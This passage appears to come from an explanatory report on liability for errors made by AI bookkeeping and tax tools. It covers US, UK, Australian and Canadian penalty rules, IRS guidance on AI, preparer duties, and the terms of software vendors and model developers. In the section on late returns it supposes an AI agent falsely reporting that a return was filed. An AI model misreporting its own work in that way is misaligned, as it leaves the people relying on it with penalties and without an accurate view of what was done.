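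A counterargument is that reasonable cause is wider than professional advice. Freeman Law reports that the Tax Court excused a Mrs Janangelo from accuracy-related penalties because she had relied on her husband to prepare their joint returns, although he was liable for the fraud penalty in the same case. Such reliance can be reasonable even if the husband has no professional licence. But a wife's trust in her husband is a weak analogy for a company's trust in a product it bought.

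The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Is AI Generated Tax Advice Making the Grade?* (2024) is the closest thing to an official American position. The service, an independent office within the IRS that helps taxpayers, warns people not to rely solely on AI-generated tax advice because they are ultimately responsible for what their returns report. It cites a Washington Post test in which two tax companies' chatbots gave wrong or irrelevant first answers to as many as half of 16 complex questions. Chatbots have improved a lot since then, but the service kept the warning when it updated the page in January 2026.

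Some lawyers read more into the IRS page than it says. Wood (2026) writes in *IRS Waives Penalties For Reasonable Cause* that, in the IRS's view, relying on AI advice that no professional has vetted is unlikely to be reasonable and so brings no relief from penalties. That is a sensible prediction, but the page doesn't mention penalties. The IRS has not been lenient about other bad sources. According to CBS News, it assessed more than $160 million in penalties in one filing season for improper claims linked to social media advice.

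AI may help the taxpayer more as evidence of effort. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar payment, opens the IRS page it cites and changes an entry as a result has made more effort than Lam did. Soled and Galler, in *Tax Advice and AI*, ask how Congress, the IRS and the courts should respond as more people get their tax advice this way. A rule that gave taxpayers credit for checking an AI answer, but not for just receiving one, would fit the existing cases quite well.

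Gray Reed raises a harder case, in which the taxpayer relies on a certified public accountant who relied on AI. The three conditions don't exclude an adviser for using software. If the company gave its accountant the loan agreement and had no sign that anything was wrong, it could well avoid the $2,100, even though the accountant used the same tool the company might have used itself. The accountant may then face penalties.

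### Returns that never arrive

An adviser's mistake is a much weaker excuse for a missed deadline. In United States v. Boyle (1985), an executor left an estate tax return to a lawyer whose office failed to put the due date on its calendar, and the return was three months late. The Supreme Court upheld the penalty because anyone can find out a deadline and make sure to meet it. The Court said it can be reasonable, however, to follow a lawyer's mistaken advice that no return is due.

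Electronic filing makes this harder on taxpayers. Wayne Lee, a Florida surgeon, signed forms authorizing his accountant to file three years of returns electronically, but the accountant never got them filed. Lee found out when an IRS officer visited him. In Lee v. United States (2023), a federal appeals court applied Boyle and left him with more than $70,000 in penalties. The National Taxpayer Advocate's *2025 Purple Book* (2024), a set of proposals to Congress, objects that Boyle dates from a time when taxpayers could mail a paper return themselves. Most now have to rely on a preparer or a software company to transmit their returns.

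An AI agent may also report that it has filed a return that the IRS rejected. The usual penalty for filing late is 5% of the unpaid tax for each month or part of a month, up to 25%. A company that files two months late with $40,000 unpaid would owe $4,000, nearly twice the penalty for the loan error. Under Boyle and Lee, the agent's false report would probably not excuse the company. The company can protect itself by checking for the IRS's own notice that it has accepted the return.

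Dealers Auto Auction leaves room for a narrow exception. The IRS relied on Boyle there too, but the court said the company was claiming that its software had failed to tell it a report was due, not that it had delegated the filing. That failure is more like bad advice than a missed deadline.

Many late filers will avoid penalties because they have a clean record. The IRS has long waived certain penalties for such taxpayers if they asked, and it is making this relief automatic. Current Federal Tax Developments' *The National Taxpayer Advocate's Perspective* reports the Advocate's estimate that the change would have helped over 1.5 million taxpayers in fiscal year 2025, compared with about 220,000 under the old system. Because the waiver depends on the taxpayer's history, it doesn't help determine whether relying on an AI agent was reasonable.

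### Reasonable care in the United Kingdom

Under Schedule 24 to the Finance Act 2007, a British company that took reasonable care owes no penalty for an inaccurate return, however large the error, since British law has no equivalent of the substantial understatement penalty. If the company was careless, the maximum penalty is 30% of the lost tax, and the maximum is higher for deliberate errors. Telling HMRC about the error reduces the penalty, especially if the company does so before it has reason to think that HMRC is about to find it.

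A British company that made the same mistake with a £50,000 repayment would underpay its corporation tax by £12,500 at the main rate of 25%.

| Behaviour | Company tells HMRC unprompted | HMRC prompts the disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | 0% to 30% (£0 to £3,750) | 15% to 30% (£1,875 to £3,750) |
| Deliberate | 20% to 70% (£2,500 to £8,750) | 35% to 70% (£4,375 to £8,750) |
| Deliberate and concealed | 30% to 100% (£3,750 to £12,500) | 50% to 100% (£6,250 to £12,500) |

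If the company took reasonable care but discovers the misposted loan a year later and does nothing, Schedule 24 allows HMRC to treat the inaccuracy as careless from then on. HMRC can also suspend a penalty for carelessness for up to two years, and cancel it if the company meets the conditions of the suspension. An obvious condition here would be that the company regularly compares each loan account with the lender's statement.

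HMRC's *Filing your tax return (part 2)* (2025), part of its GfC13 guidelines, explains what care involves. It quotes an Upper Tribunal judge in the Hicks case (2020), which arose from a tax avoidance scheme: "a taxpayer making a self-assessment must take care to get the assessment right". Taxpayers must take care over the facts as well as the law. HMRC expects the steps a prudent and reasonable person would take, in proportion to the uncertainty, the tax at stake and the complexity of the arrangements. One of its examples is checking the wording of contracts, which for the loan would mean opening the loan agreement, a task of a few minutes.

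HMRC accepts that a small business has fewer resources than a large one, and it doesn't require taxpayers to get professional advice if they can be satisfied without it. A taxpayer who hires an adviser should choose one who is trained and competent for the task, supply all the facts, and check the work as far as they are able. The company remains liable for its agent's careless errors unless it took reasonable care to avoid them. These rules are close in practice to the three American conditions, and "trained and competent" again describes a person.

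HMRC also recommends that taxpayers report significant doubts with the return, under the heading "Novel or uncertain position". It quotes a tribunal that did not regard a taxpayer who identifies an uncertainty as making a false statement. If an AI tool posts a doubtful entry without marking it, the user has no chance to resolve the doubt or disclose it. But disclosure is meant for doubts that remain after a proper effort to resolve them, so the loan would not qualify, because the agreement resolves the doubt.

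Flanagan's *4 ways AI can help with your tax return* reports that HMRC told the consumer group Which? that customers who choose to use AI tools remain responsible for the accuracy of their returns and should check them carefully before filing. The article also cites a 2026 Starling Bank survey in which one in five sole traders used AI for tax and accounting.

### Australia and Canada

Australia's penalty for a false or misleading statement starts at 25% of the tax shortfall for a lack of reasonable care, 50% for recklessness and 75% for intentional disregard of the law. Under a written safe harbour, a taxpayer who gives a registered tax agent all the relevant information does not pay the penalty for the agent's carelessness. An AI tool is not a registered agent, so a business that uses one to prepare its own return does not get this protection and has to show that it took reasonable care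 itself.

Canada is more forgiving of honest mistakes. Its main penalty for false statements, 50% of the understated tax, applies only to statements made knowingly or with gross negligence, which is much worse than ordinary carelessness. A Canadian company whose tool recorded one loan in the wrong account would probably owe only the tax and interest. If the company had ignored repeated warnings about the account, it could expect the tax authority to argue that it was grossly negligent.

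### When the authority's own chatbot is wrong

A taxpayer who follows the tax authority's own answer generally still bears the risk that it is wrong. *Tax Court Ruling* (Berry, 2026) reports a decision that verbal advice from an IRS representative is not legally binding. Congress requires the IRS to cancel a penalty that results from its own mistaken written advice, but only if an officer or employee gave the advice in reply to a specific written request and the taxpayer supplied accurate facts. This protection may well not cover an automated written reply, because no officer or employee wrote it for that taxpayer.

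The IRS chatbot gives preprogrammed answers, mostly about unpaid balances and missing returns, and does not use generative AI. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) tested it in March 2025. TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026) found that 29 responses across 206 question paths needed improvement, some because of broken links. For 44 of the 53 keywords tested, the chatbot failed to recognize the keyword or gave an insufficient response, and in some cases it displayed computer code. These are mostly failures to help, which are less dangerous than confident wrong answers. TIGTA also found that the IRS had never assessed the chat service's accuracy, and that it asked users whether the chatbot had helped but did not collect their answers. The IRS says it has since corrected the broken links and insufficient responses.

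In October 2025, Canada's Auditor General reported that the Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot, Charlie, had answered two of the office's six test questions correctly.

GOV.UK Chat, a generative system that the British government officially launched in May 2026, draws on more than 80,000 pages of official guidance. It scored 90% for accuracy in the government's final testing. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) suggests a lower figure for tax, although from far fewer questions. The chatbot correctly handled a question about £5,000 of bank interest. But it told a user who was giving a house to a sister that no capital gains tax would arise, even though the law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value. Asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension must repay a winter fuel payment, it answered "No" and only later advised checking total income, to which the £35,000 limit applies.

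Omissions are harder for a user to notice. When Which? asked about tax on rent, the answer gave the right allowance and reporting limits but left out the choice between the £1,000 allowance and actual expenses, and the rule that a landlord cannot simply deduct mortgage interest.

A taxpayer who follows a wrong answer from GOV.UK Chat still owes the tax. According to Which?, HMRC has to stand by a wrong answer only if the taxpayer had good reason to trust it and collecting the tax would be unfair enough to amount to an abuse of power. HMRC considers whether the advice was clear and unconditional, whether it influenced what the taxpayer did, and whether the taxpayer would be worse off. The app repeatedly warns users to check the linked guidance, which makes these conditions hard to meet, and Which? doubts that an AI error would overturn a fine.

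The answer might still help the user show reasonable care, particularly if they gave the full facts and the linked page was unclear. LITRG advises users to take screenshots. The app keeps a conversation for 90 days, and HMRC may write about the return long after that.

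## What must an accountant or tax preparer check before relying on AI?

A company that gave its accountant the loan agreement can probably avoid the $2,100 penalty, even if the accountant let AI do the work. The accountant is then responsible for the deduction. American and British rules require accountants to take enough care over the result, but no general rule in either country forbids them to use AI or sets a test that a tool must pass.

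### Who has to follow Circular 230

Circular 230, the Treasury's rules for people who deal with the IRS for clients, covers lawyers, certified public accountants, enrolled agents (tax advisers licensed by the IRS) and two kinds of pension specialist. It does not cover everyone who prepares returns for money. According to the IRS's *Drawing the Line* (2026), merely preparing a return is not "practice" before the IRS, as a federal appeals court held in Loving v. IRS (2014).

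A paid preparer without one of these credentials can therefore use an AI tool on clients' records without being subject to Circular 230, unless the preparer has joined a voluntary IRS program. As a result, the preparers with the least training have the fewest professional duties to check AI. The tax code's preparer penalties apply to preparers with and without these credentials.

### The IRS alert, rule by rule

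On June 24, 2026, the IRS's Office of Professional Responsibility (OPR), which enforces Circular 230, issued Alert 2026-19, "Introductory Guidelines for Responsible AI Use in Federal Tax Practice". National Law Review's *IRS Office of Professional Responsibility (OPR) Issues AI Guidance* (2026) notes that the alert applies existing duties and creates no new ones. Stromsem's *OPR Guidance on Use of AI in Tax Practice* (2026) says the alert is broad and general, partly because the technology is still changing. OPR can discipline an accountant for breaking one of the rules behind the alert, but not for ignoring the alert itself.

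Section 10.22 of the circular requires due diligence in preparing and filing returns. *IRS Sets Introductory Guidelines on AI Use for Tax Professionals* (Bramwell, 2026) reprints the alert, in which OPR tells practitioners to review thoroughly "all AI-created documents and language" and to verify the facts, citations and calculations. OPR seems to have had memos and letters in mind rather than a ledger with 12,000 AI-coded entries, but the tax return that relies on the ledger is a document, and the $50,000 is one of the facts to verify in it.

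Section 10.22 of the eCFR's *Duties and Restrictions Relating to Practice Before the Internal Revenue Service*, the government's online text of the rules, also presumes diligence when a practitioner relies on "the work product of another person" after taking reasonable care in engaging, supervising, training and evaluating that person. Software is not a person, and OPR's discussion of diligence doesn't extend the presumption to it. So an accountant who reviews the work of a junior bookkeeper who used AI may benefit from the presumption, while an accountant who used the same tool directly probably has to show diligence some other way. Proper supervision of the junior would include asking how they used the tool.

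Section 10.35 requires practitioners to be competent, which OPR takes to include understanding how AI systems work and where they fail. In the loan example, an accountant can tell which entries need a second look just by knowing that the tool reads the bank feed and not the loan agreement. OPR's own guidance describes generative AI programs as open-source, which the leading chatbots are not.

Section 10.36 requires whoever runs a firm's tax practice to take reasonable steps to ensure that the firm has adequate procedures. For AI, that means staff training, rules for handling data, monitoring of accuracy, vetting of outside tools, and a record of all this. OPR can discipline that person only for willfulness, recklessness or gross incompetence, and only if people at the firm have shown a pattern of breaking the rules. One misposted loan would not be enough, but the risk of discipline would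 be greater if the firm let a tool post entries for hundreds of clients and never checked any of them.

For written tax advice, section 10.37 requires practitioners to make reasonable efforts to find the relevant facts and forbids them to rely on statements that it would be unreasonable to trust. OPR adds that relying on a system may be unreasonable if its logic is opaque. A more workable reading than the literal one is that the accountant must be able to support the conclusion without the AI. The literal reading would rule out nearly every language model, because nobody can fully trace how one reaches an answer. Under the workable reading, the accountant should read the loan agreement before telling the company in writing that its payments to the bank are deductible.

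Section 10.27 prohibits "unconscionable" fees, and OPR warns that billing clients for time that AI saved may break this rule. Firms should tell clients about the AI work, in general or specific terms as needed, and credit them with any savings. National Law Review gives the example of a task that AI cuts from eight hours to two, and notes that OPR doesn't address what the firm spends on licences and training. A firm that bills by the hour can charge for the time it spends carefully checking the AI's work, but a firm that charges a fixed fee pays for that checking out of its profit.

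The tax code has civil and criminal penalties for disclosing a client's return information without authorization, and OPR's alert says client data should go only into secure AI that the firm has approved. An accountant who pastes the client's loan agreement into a personal chatbot account could break the law even if the chatbot's answer about the $50,000 is right.

Four days after the alert, the IRS moved OPR and the office that registers return preparers into a new Tax Professional Management Office. The IRS's *Statement on new Tax Professional Management Office (TPMO)* (2026) says that both offices will keep their missions and operate independently. Former officials and preparer groups had opposed the merger as a conflict of interest, according to Bloomberg Law's *IRS to Create New Office for Tax Professionals Starting June 28* (2026). The head of the new office previously ran the registration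 office. It is too early to say whether the change will affect how strictly the AI guidelines are enforced.

### When the preparer pays a penalty

Section 6694 of the tax code penalizes any paid preparer whose return understates the tax because of an unreasonable position. The U.S. Code's *Understatement of taxpayer's liability by tax return preparer* has two levels:

| Conduct | Penalty for each return |
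|---|---|
| The preparer knew, or reasonably should have known, of a position without substantial authority (or, if the return disclosed it, without a reasonable basis) | $1,000, or 50% of the preparer's income from the return if that is more |
| The preparer willfully understated the tax, or recklessly or intentionally disregarded the rules | $5,000, or 75% of that income if that is more |

If the accountant in the loan example charged $3,000 for the return, the penalty would be $1,500 at the lower level and $5,000 at the higher one. Refunding the fee would not reduce the penalty, because the Treasury's regulation does not subtract refunds from the preparer's income. Tax Notes' *Section 6694 penalties applicable to tax return preparers*, which reproduces the regulation, still shows 50% for willful conduct, but Congress raised that figure to 75% in 2015.

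AI does not make it harder to find the responsible person. The regulation treats one individual within a firm as primarily responsible for each position on a return, and this is generally whoever signed it. The firm can owe a penalty too. (Whether a software maker can itself be a "preparer" is a separate question.)

No authority supports deducting loan principal, so the penalty depends on whether the accountant should have known the return deducted it. A preparer can generally rely in good faith on information from the client without auditing the client's books, but must ask questions if the information appears incorrect or incomplete. Section 10.34(d) of Circular 230 has nearly the same rule.

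In one of the regulation's examples, a preparer notices that a client has supplied no interest statement for a bank account that earned significant income the year before. The preparer asks about other income, and the client produces the statement but doesn't mention a second account. The preparer owes no penalty for omitting the second account's interest. The unchanged loan balance is a similar gap, and one question to the client would probably resolve it.

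This protection is much stronger when the AI belongs to the client. If the client's tool coded the payments, the finished ledger is information from the client, and the accountant may rely on it until something looks wrong. If the accountant's tool did the coding, the client supplied only an accurate bank feed, so the mistake is part of the accountant's work.

A harder middle case arises when the accountant knows that an AI tool produced the client's ledger and that nobody at the company reviewed it. The regulation has no special rule for this, but it bars preparers from ignoring the implications of what they actually know. As more people learn how often AI picks the wrong account, it will become harder to argue that an unreviewed AI ledger raises no questions.

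Preparers also have a reasonable cause defence, but it is poorly suited to AI mistakes. *Avoiding Tax Return Preparer Penalties* explains that the defence fails if the same or similar errors recur on numerous returns. A human bookkeeper who miscodes one client's loan may get the next one right, but a tool that wrongly records loan payments as expenses will tend to do so for every client with a similar loan. A firm with 40 such clients could lose the defence for all of them.

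### What the professional bodies require

SSTS 1.4, an enforceable standard of the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), has governed reliance on tools since January 2024. It binds AICPA members and accountants in the states that have adopted it. It expressly permits reasonable reliance on tax software, research libraries and AI if the accountant uses professional judgment and takes care.

The Tax Adviser's *SSTS 1.4* suggests that small firms that cannot test every feature of a product ask whether the vendor updates it when the tax law changes, whether it pulls in unintended data such as last year's income, and whether it suits the complexity of the case and the staff who will use it. If an accountant keeps finding errors, the firm should reconsider the tool. A firm that automates filing should regularly confirm that the IRS accepted each return, which would protect clients from the lost returns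 in Lee. The column also recommends tools that can answer "unknown" over tools that may make something up.

Its advice to favor subscription software from well-known, well-reviewed companies is weaker. The Tax Adviser's *Tax ethical standards in data protection and reliance on tools* also counts good reviews from other practitioners in a product's favor in each of its worked cases. A good reputation is some evidence that a company will still be in business next year, but little evidence that its product separates principal from interest.

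In Britain, the professional bodies that share the code Professional Conduct in Relation to Taxation (PCRT) published guidance on AI on January 19, 2026. The version from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), *Topical guidance covering the application of PCRT*, makes members responsible for any work they produce, with or without AI. It applies to in-house accountants as well as those with clients. A member who breaks the code can face disciplinary proceedings.

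ICAEW's guidance is more practical than the American alert. Some tax return software lets users make human review optional, and ICAEW tells members to find out what the software automates and make sure someone can review the data before submission. It also advises caution with each new version until it has proved at least as good as the old one. Vendors replace AI models every few months, so a firm could have to repeat its tests several times a year. For the middle case above, ICAEW tells members to be skeptical of client information that AI may have generated.

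Members should be able to explain a conclusion to the client even if AI produced it. For example, if the company asks why $50,000 of loan payments appears under expenses, the member should be able to give a reason beyond the software having put it there. ICAEW suggests keeping prompts and screenshots as evidence of reasonable care.

ICAEW tells members to treat AI output like the work of a less experienced junior colleague. The comparison is right about responsibility, because a partner has always answered for a junior's mistakes, but it is less useful for predicting where the mistakes will be. A junior who doesn't recognize a payment usually asks someone, while a model may code it without flagging it. As in the crypto accounting test, a model's mistakes tend to be in the choice of account rather than the amount, and few are the typing errors a reviewer would look for in a junior's work.

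Accountants in many other countries follow codes based on the one from the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants. Since December 2024, that code has required accountants to decide whether using a technology's output is appropriate for their purpose before they use it. Relevant factors include whether anyone has tested the technology for that purpose, whether the accountant can understand and explain it, and whether the inputs are suitable. For example, a bank feed is a suitable input for calculating a cash total but a poor one for deciding how to classify a payment to a lender.

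Australia's Tax Practitioners Board registers tax agents and enforces a statutory code. The code requires agents to take reasonable care to establish a client's circumstances and apply the tax law correctly, and it bars them from passing on client information without permission. In its guidance on reasonable care, the Board doesn't generally expect agents to audit a client's records, but it does expect them to ask questions when the figures look doubtful. Agents would therefore be expected to handle the loan much as they would under the American rules.

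### Discipline, malpractice and the engagement letter

Discipline under Circular 230 can mean censure, suspension, disbarment from practice before the IRS, or a monetary penalty. The IRS's Office of Professional Responsibility (OPR) can punish a breach of the diligence rule only if it was willful, and a breach of the rules on competence, procedures or written advice only if the practitioner was at least reckless or grossly incompetent. The client receives nothing when OPR disciplines its accountant.

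A client who wants compensation has to sue for malpractice. *What Do I Do When I Miss a Deadline Outline* (2015), by the tax law firm Klasing & Associates, describes two versions of the claim. In tort, the accountant must use the skill, care and diligence that other members of the profession normally use in similar circumstances. In contract, the accountant must perform the agreed task diligently and competently. The two are very similar in practice, and a court may hold a tax specialist to a higher standard. The client must also prove that the failure caused a loss, and the size of that loss.

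In the loan example, the company generally cannot recover the $10,500 in tax, because it would have owed that with correct books. It can claim the $2,100 penalty and the cost of correcting the return. American courts disagree about whether it can recover interest, since it had the use of the money in the meantime. A company that lost a buyer because its books showed $50,000 too much debt would have a larger claim but more trouble proving it.

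Courts judge whether an accountant was careless by what competent accountants do, and with AI that is still unsettled. The parties to a lawsuit would probably call expert witnesses, who could cite Alert 2026-19 and SSTS 1.4 as evidence of good practice, even though neither gives clients a right to sue. *Better late than never* (Covino and Reimer, 2026) calls the alert "long overdue" but also "not new at all". The second point helps clients, because it makes it hard for an accountant to argue that the duty to review began in June 2026.

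Here is how the loan error would probably turn out for the accountant who charged $3,000:

| What happened | Section 6694 penalty | Circular 230 discipline | Malpractice claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's tool miscoded the payments and nothing looked odd to the accountant | None | None | Weak |
| The company's tool miscoded them, and the accountant saw the unchanged loan balance but didn't ask | Probably $1,500 | Unlikely for one return | Good |
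| The accountant's tool miscoded them and nobody reviewed the entries | Probably $1,500 | Possible if the firm works this way for every client | Strong |
| The accountant knew the payments were principal and deducted them anyway | $5,000 | Likely | Strong, unless the company agreed to it |

Section 10.21 of Treasury Circular 230 requires an accountant who discovers the mistake a year later to promptly tell the company about it and explain the consequences. It does not require the accountant to tell the IRS.

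The engagement letter, the contract between accountant and client, can change some of these results. It can limit the job to preparing a return from the client's ledger, without reviewing how the client categorized its payments. It can require the client to send the lender's year-end statement, and a client who never sent it would have a weaker claim. It can also cap damages, although British courts enforce a cap only if it is reasonable and many American states won't enforce one against gross negligence.

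An engagement letter cannot change who owes the tax, and it does not bind the IRS. A clause saying that the accountant will not review the books, or that the firm may use AI, doesn't excuse the accountant from asking about a figure that looks wrong, because that duty comes from the Treasury's rules and not from the contract. ICAEW suggests including a statement that the firm may use AI-enabled software, and discussing AI directly with the client before the work starts if it is fundamental to the work. A client who signs has agreed to the use of AI, but probably not to careless review.

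### Invented sources are not wrong ledgers

The AI failures that have publicly embarrassed professionals so far mostly involve invented sources. Clinco v. Commissioner, which the Tax Court decided in February 2026, concerned the 2015 return of Peter Clinco, a lawyer who co-owned a restaurant. The IRS analyzed his bank deposits and concluded that the return left out more than $2.2 million of the restaurant's receipts. It also disallowed $56,798 of depreciation. According to Journal of Accountancy's *A recipe for sanctions*, the court upheld both findings.

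In Holmes (2026), *Clinco v. Commissioner*, the judge criticized Clinco's lawyer for briefs that cited cases that do not exist. That was the AI problem in the case, which also involved missing receipts that nobody blamed on AI. Parker Tax Publishing's *Tax Court Chides Attorney for Apparent AI-Generated Case Cites* (2026) counts three such citations and notes that the court imposed no sanctions. Bloomberg Government's *Tax Court Navigates AI Misuse Rules for Self-Represented Filers* reports that Judge Holmes later said the court wants to "proceed gingerly". More than three-quarters of the court's cases involve people without a lawyer, who are not bound by professional ethics rules.

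OPR's alert cites a report of more than 230 pages that Deloitte Australia wrote for the Australian government, which published it in July 2025. The report contained invented quotations from a judge, references to reports that don't exist, and books credited to the wrong authors. Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee. The refund was a commercial settlement, not a sanction, although OPR presents the case as an example of sanctions spreading beyond lawyers.

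Neither case shows what happens when AI miscodes a ledger. Both may have become public because invented sources are easy to catch. Anyone can look up a cited case and find that it doesn't exist, and an opposing lawyer has good reason to do so. By contrast, only the company and its bank hold the statement that exposes the loan error. The lack of similar bookkeeping scandals is therefore weak evidence that the bookkeeping is right.

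### Can people really check this much work?

All of these rules depend on a person reviewing the AI's work. But reviewing work that looks correct is slow and dull, people are bad at it, and doing it properly may use up the time the AI saved.

A bookkeeper who spends 30 seconds on each entry would need more than eight hours a month to review 1,000 transactions. That is enough time to see that a payment to First National is in a plausible category, but not to check it against the loan agreement. Sampling is quicker but misses rare errors. If twelve of a year's 12,000 entries are loan payments, a random sample of 50 entries has about a 5% chance of including one.

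People also tend to accept a machine's output. ICAEW warns its members about automation bias, "a tendency to favour output generated from automated systems" even when there is reason to doubt it. The best experiments come from other fields. In a 2023 study in *Radiology* by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced rated about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and about 45%. A bookkeeper can look up a loan balance in a way that a radiologist cannot look up a diagnosis, but it would be surprising if accountants were immune to this bias.

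Guidance from the profession does not require accountants to recheck everything. ICAEW recommends a risk-based review of AI output, and the *SSTS 1.4* column says that controls should depend on what would happen if the tool failed. A tool should also make the work more efficient without making it worse, so a firm shouldn't use one for a job if checking cancels the efficiency gain. OPR's instruction to review all AI-created documents thoroughly appears stricter, and a firm that checks only a sample of its AI entries cannot be sure of satisfying OPR.

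Checking selected entries against outside documents works well when the accountant knows in advance which entries are risky. Comparing the loan balance with the lender's statement takes a few minutes, while reading the ledger line by line may never find an error in that balance. Outside documents also settle how to record large purchases, payments to the owner and tax accounts. This approach is less useful for omissions, because even a careful review of the AI's entries will not reveal a supplier bill that it never entered.

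A tool that left the lender's payments uncoded and prompted for an explanation would have alerted the accountant to the problem. But before signing up, a small firm can do little to find out how often a product does this, and has to rely on the vendor's claims.

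## When does the software vendor or the AI developer have to pay?

A vendor's contract usually promises much less than its advertising. Ryan Costello, a former US congressman who now runs a consulting firm, complains in Bloomberg Government's *IRS Standards on AI and Tax Preparation Would Protect Businesses* (2026) that accounting software companies promote AI tools while "passing liability to clients". The companies' standard terms largely support his complaint. A vendor may pay for an arithmetic error in its software, but it will pay little or nothing for a transaction recorded in the wrong account.

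### What the customer agrees to

Intuit's *U.S. Terms of Service* (2026) covers QuickBooks Online, whose agent sorts payments into accounts. Intuit supplies the product "as-is", does not warrant that it is accurate, and makes customers "solely responsible" for the results of using its AI assistants. If the law implies a warranty that Intuit cannot exclude, the terms limit it to 60 days from purchase. A business that discovers a year of miscoded loan payments while preparing its accounts would be too late to rely on that warranty.

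The contract also caps Intuit's liability at $100 or the fees from the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. It excludes lost profits and indirect losses, so a customer could not claim for a sale of the business that fell through because the accounts were wrong.

Xero's *Terms of use* (2026) also cap liability at 12 months' fees and exclude any loss from "legal, tax or accounting compliance issues". That exclusion covers most of the losses a customer would expect from a wrong entry in accounting software. The terms require customers to verify any information from Xero that they use to meet their tax obligations.

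Intuit (for TurboTax) and H&R Block make limited promises about the accuracy of their tax filing services. The table compares the terms that matter most when an entry is wrong.

| Product | Vendor's promise about accuracy | What the customer must check | The most the vendor pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuickBooks Online | None | The work of the AI assistants | 12 months' fees, or $100 if greater |
| Xero | None | Anything used for tax or compliance | 12 months' fees, and nothing for tax or accounting compliance losses |
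| TurboTax Online | Calculations only, or an expert's work in some versions | Imported data and the finished return | Penalty and interest under the guarantee, otherwise as for QuickBooks |
| H&R Block software (2024 tax year) | Arithmetic, and the work of its reviewers | The information entered and any errors the program identifies | $10,000 of penalty and interest |

Accountants who buy professional tools get similar terms. Thomson Reuters' *Product specific terms* generally caps the vendor's liability for the audit software Inflo at 12 months' fees, even if the vendor was negligent or misrepresented something.

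Customers may also have to indemnify the vendor, which means covering its losses. If a bank lends money based on the wrong accounts and then sues Xero, the customer would have to cover Xero's losses from that claim unless they arose from, for example, Xero's breach of its terms or a material error that was "solely" Xero's responsibility. Xero could argue that an error is not solely its responsibility if the customer had a chance to review the entry. Under the broader terms for a test version of Xero's AI assistant, customers accept all the risks and indemnify Xero against any loss connected with their use of it.

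American customers of Intuit must take a dispute to small claims court or to arbitration, a private hearing before a paid decision-maker. They cannot bring a class action, and an arbitrator's finding for one customer has no effect on another's case. So if an AI tool miscodes the same kind of payment for thousands of businesses, each would have to prove the problem separately.

### What an accuracy guarantee covers

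TurboTax's *Tax Return Lifetime Guarantee* advertises "100% accurate calculations" for the seven-year life of a return, but the detailed terms are narrower. Intuit repays a penalty or interest only if it is due solely to a calculation error, and it never pays the tax itself. The customer must claim within 30 days of the assessment, and loses the protection if Intuit announces a fix in time and the customer doesn't file a corrected return.

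The guarantee also excludes "misclassification of information on the tax return", which describes the loan error exactly. Another clause removes responsibility for "disallowed deductions".

Intuit pays even less under two other TurboTax guarantees. Under one, if another method of preparing the return produces a larger refund from the same information, Intuit refunds the price of the product, or pays $30 if the customer used a free version. Under the other, it explains what to expect in an audit but does not represent the customer.

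H&R Block's guarantee for 2024 returns covers up to $10,000 in penalties and interest caused by the program's arithmetic errors. It excludes unsupportable deductions and wrong information from third parties, even if the program imported that information automatically. H&R Block offers to pay additional tax only under a separate service plan that costs extra. FreeTaxUSA's *Accuracy Guarantee* also covers penalties and interest from calculation errors, but not from inaccurate information the customer supplied.

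These guarantees protect customers against the least likely kind of mistake, because the vendor can test a tax engine against known returns before releasing it. Vendors leave customers with the much greater risk that the AI chooses the wrong account.

Customers who pay for a human expert get more protection. Under the "100% Accurate, Expert Approved" guarantee, Intuit repays penalties and interest that are due solely to the expert's mistake, and misclassification is not among the listed exclusions. If the expert had the loan agreement and still deducted the principal, Intuit would probably have to pay. Intuit has promised investors that its experts take "accountability" for a return, which under this guarantee amounts to repaying the penalty and interest.

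The guarantee may not cover bookkeeping errors made in QuickBooks. It does not apply if the customer failed to provide accurate information, and business customers must give the expert clean, reconciled books. TurboTax can import data from QuickBooks, but Intuit makes the customer responsible for verifying it. If Intuit's bookkeeping agent miscoded the loan and Intuit's tax expert relied on the ledger, Intuit could treat the mistake as the customer's inaccurate information. The company in the loan example could not use the service anyway, because it does not support ordinary corporations.

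### How the terms stack up

A vendor that uses another company's AI model has to accept much the same disclaimers from the model developer.

Under an older version of OpenAI's *Business terms*, OpenAI promised that its service would match its documentation, but not that the output would be accurate. A software vendor building on the service was solely responsible for evaluating the output, with human review where appropriate. OpenAI's liability was capped at 12 months' fees, with exceptions such as gross negligence. The vendor also had to indemnify OpenAI against other people's claims about the vendor's product, and the cap did not apply to that indemnity.

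Software vendors pass the AI developer's warning on to the businesses that use their software, and those businesses have nobody to pass it on to. In a 2025 version of its commercial terms, Anthropic required its customers to tell their own users not to rely on factual statements in the output without checking them. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* lists three software contracts that repeat Anthropic's warning to the next customer and bind that customer to Anthropic's terms.

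Suppose an AI tool makes the loan error for 5,000 businesses and each loses $3,600, for a total of $18 million. If the vendor charges each business $1,200 a year and its liability is capped at that amount, the vendor pays at most $6 million and the businesses bear at least $12 million. If the vendor paid the model developer $2 million that year, it can recover at most $2 million from the developer, and only if the developer broke their contract.

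A business might try to avoid this by suing the model developer directly. But the cap in Intuit's contract also covers claims against its suppliers, which could include the developer of a model it uses. OpenAI's older terms would require the vendor to cover the developer's losses from such a claim. If the vendor's contract with the business had an indemnity as broad as the one for Xero's test assistant, the vendor could then try to recover those losses from the business. A court might well refuse to make a customer pay for losses from its own claim, but a lawyer would have to consider the risk.

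Users who do their books in a general chatbot deal directly with its developer. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) describe the output of its financial services product as informational and leave customers responsible for their decisions. They also make users responsible for what Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, do for them, and for supervising the agents as the task requires. Under these terms, a business owner who has a Dot keep the books is responsible if it miscodes a loan.

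A developer can accept liability for what its model produces. OpenAI indemnifies its business customers if someone sues them because the output infringes intellectual property rights, but it has not accepted liability for inaccurate output.

### What the company in the loan example would recover

The company's loss is the $2,100 penalty plus, say, $1,500 for an accountant to correct the books and the return. As in a malpractice claim, it does not include the $10,500 in tax. If the company paid $100 a month for the tool and liability is capped at one year's fees, it could recover only $1,200 of the $3,600 and would bear the other $2,400.

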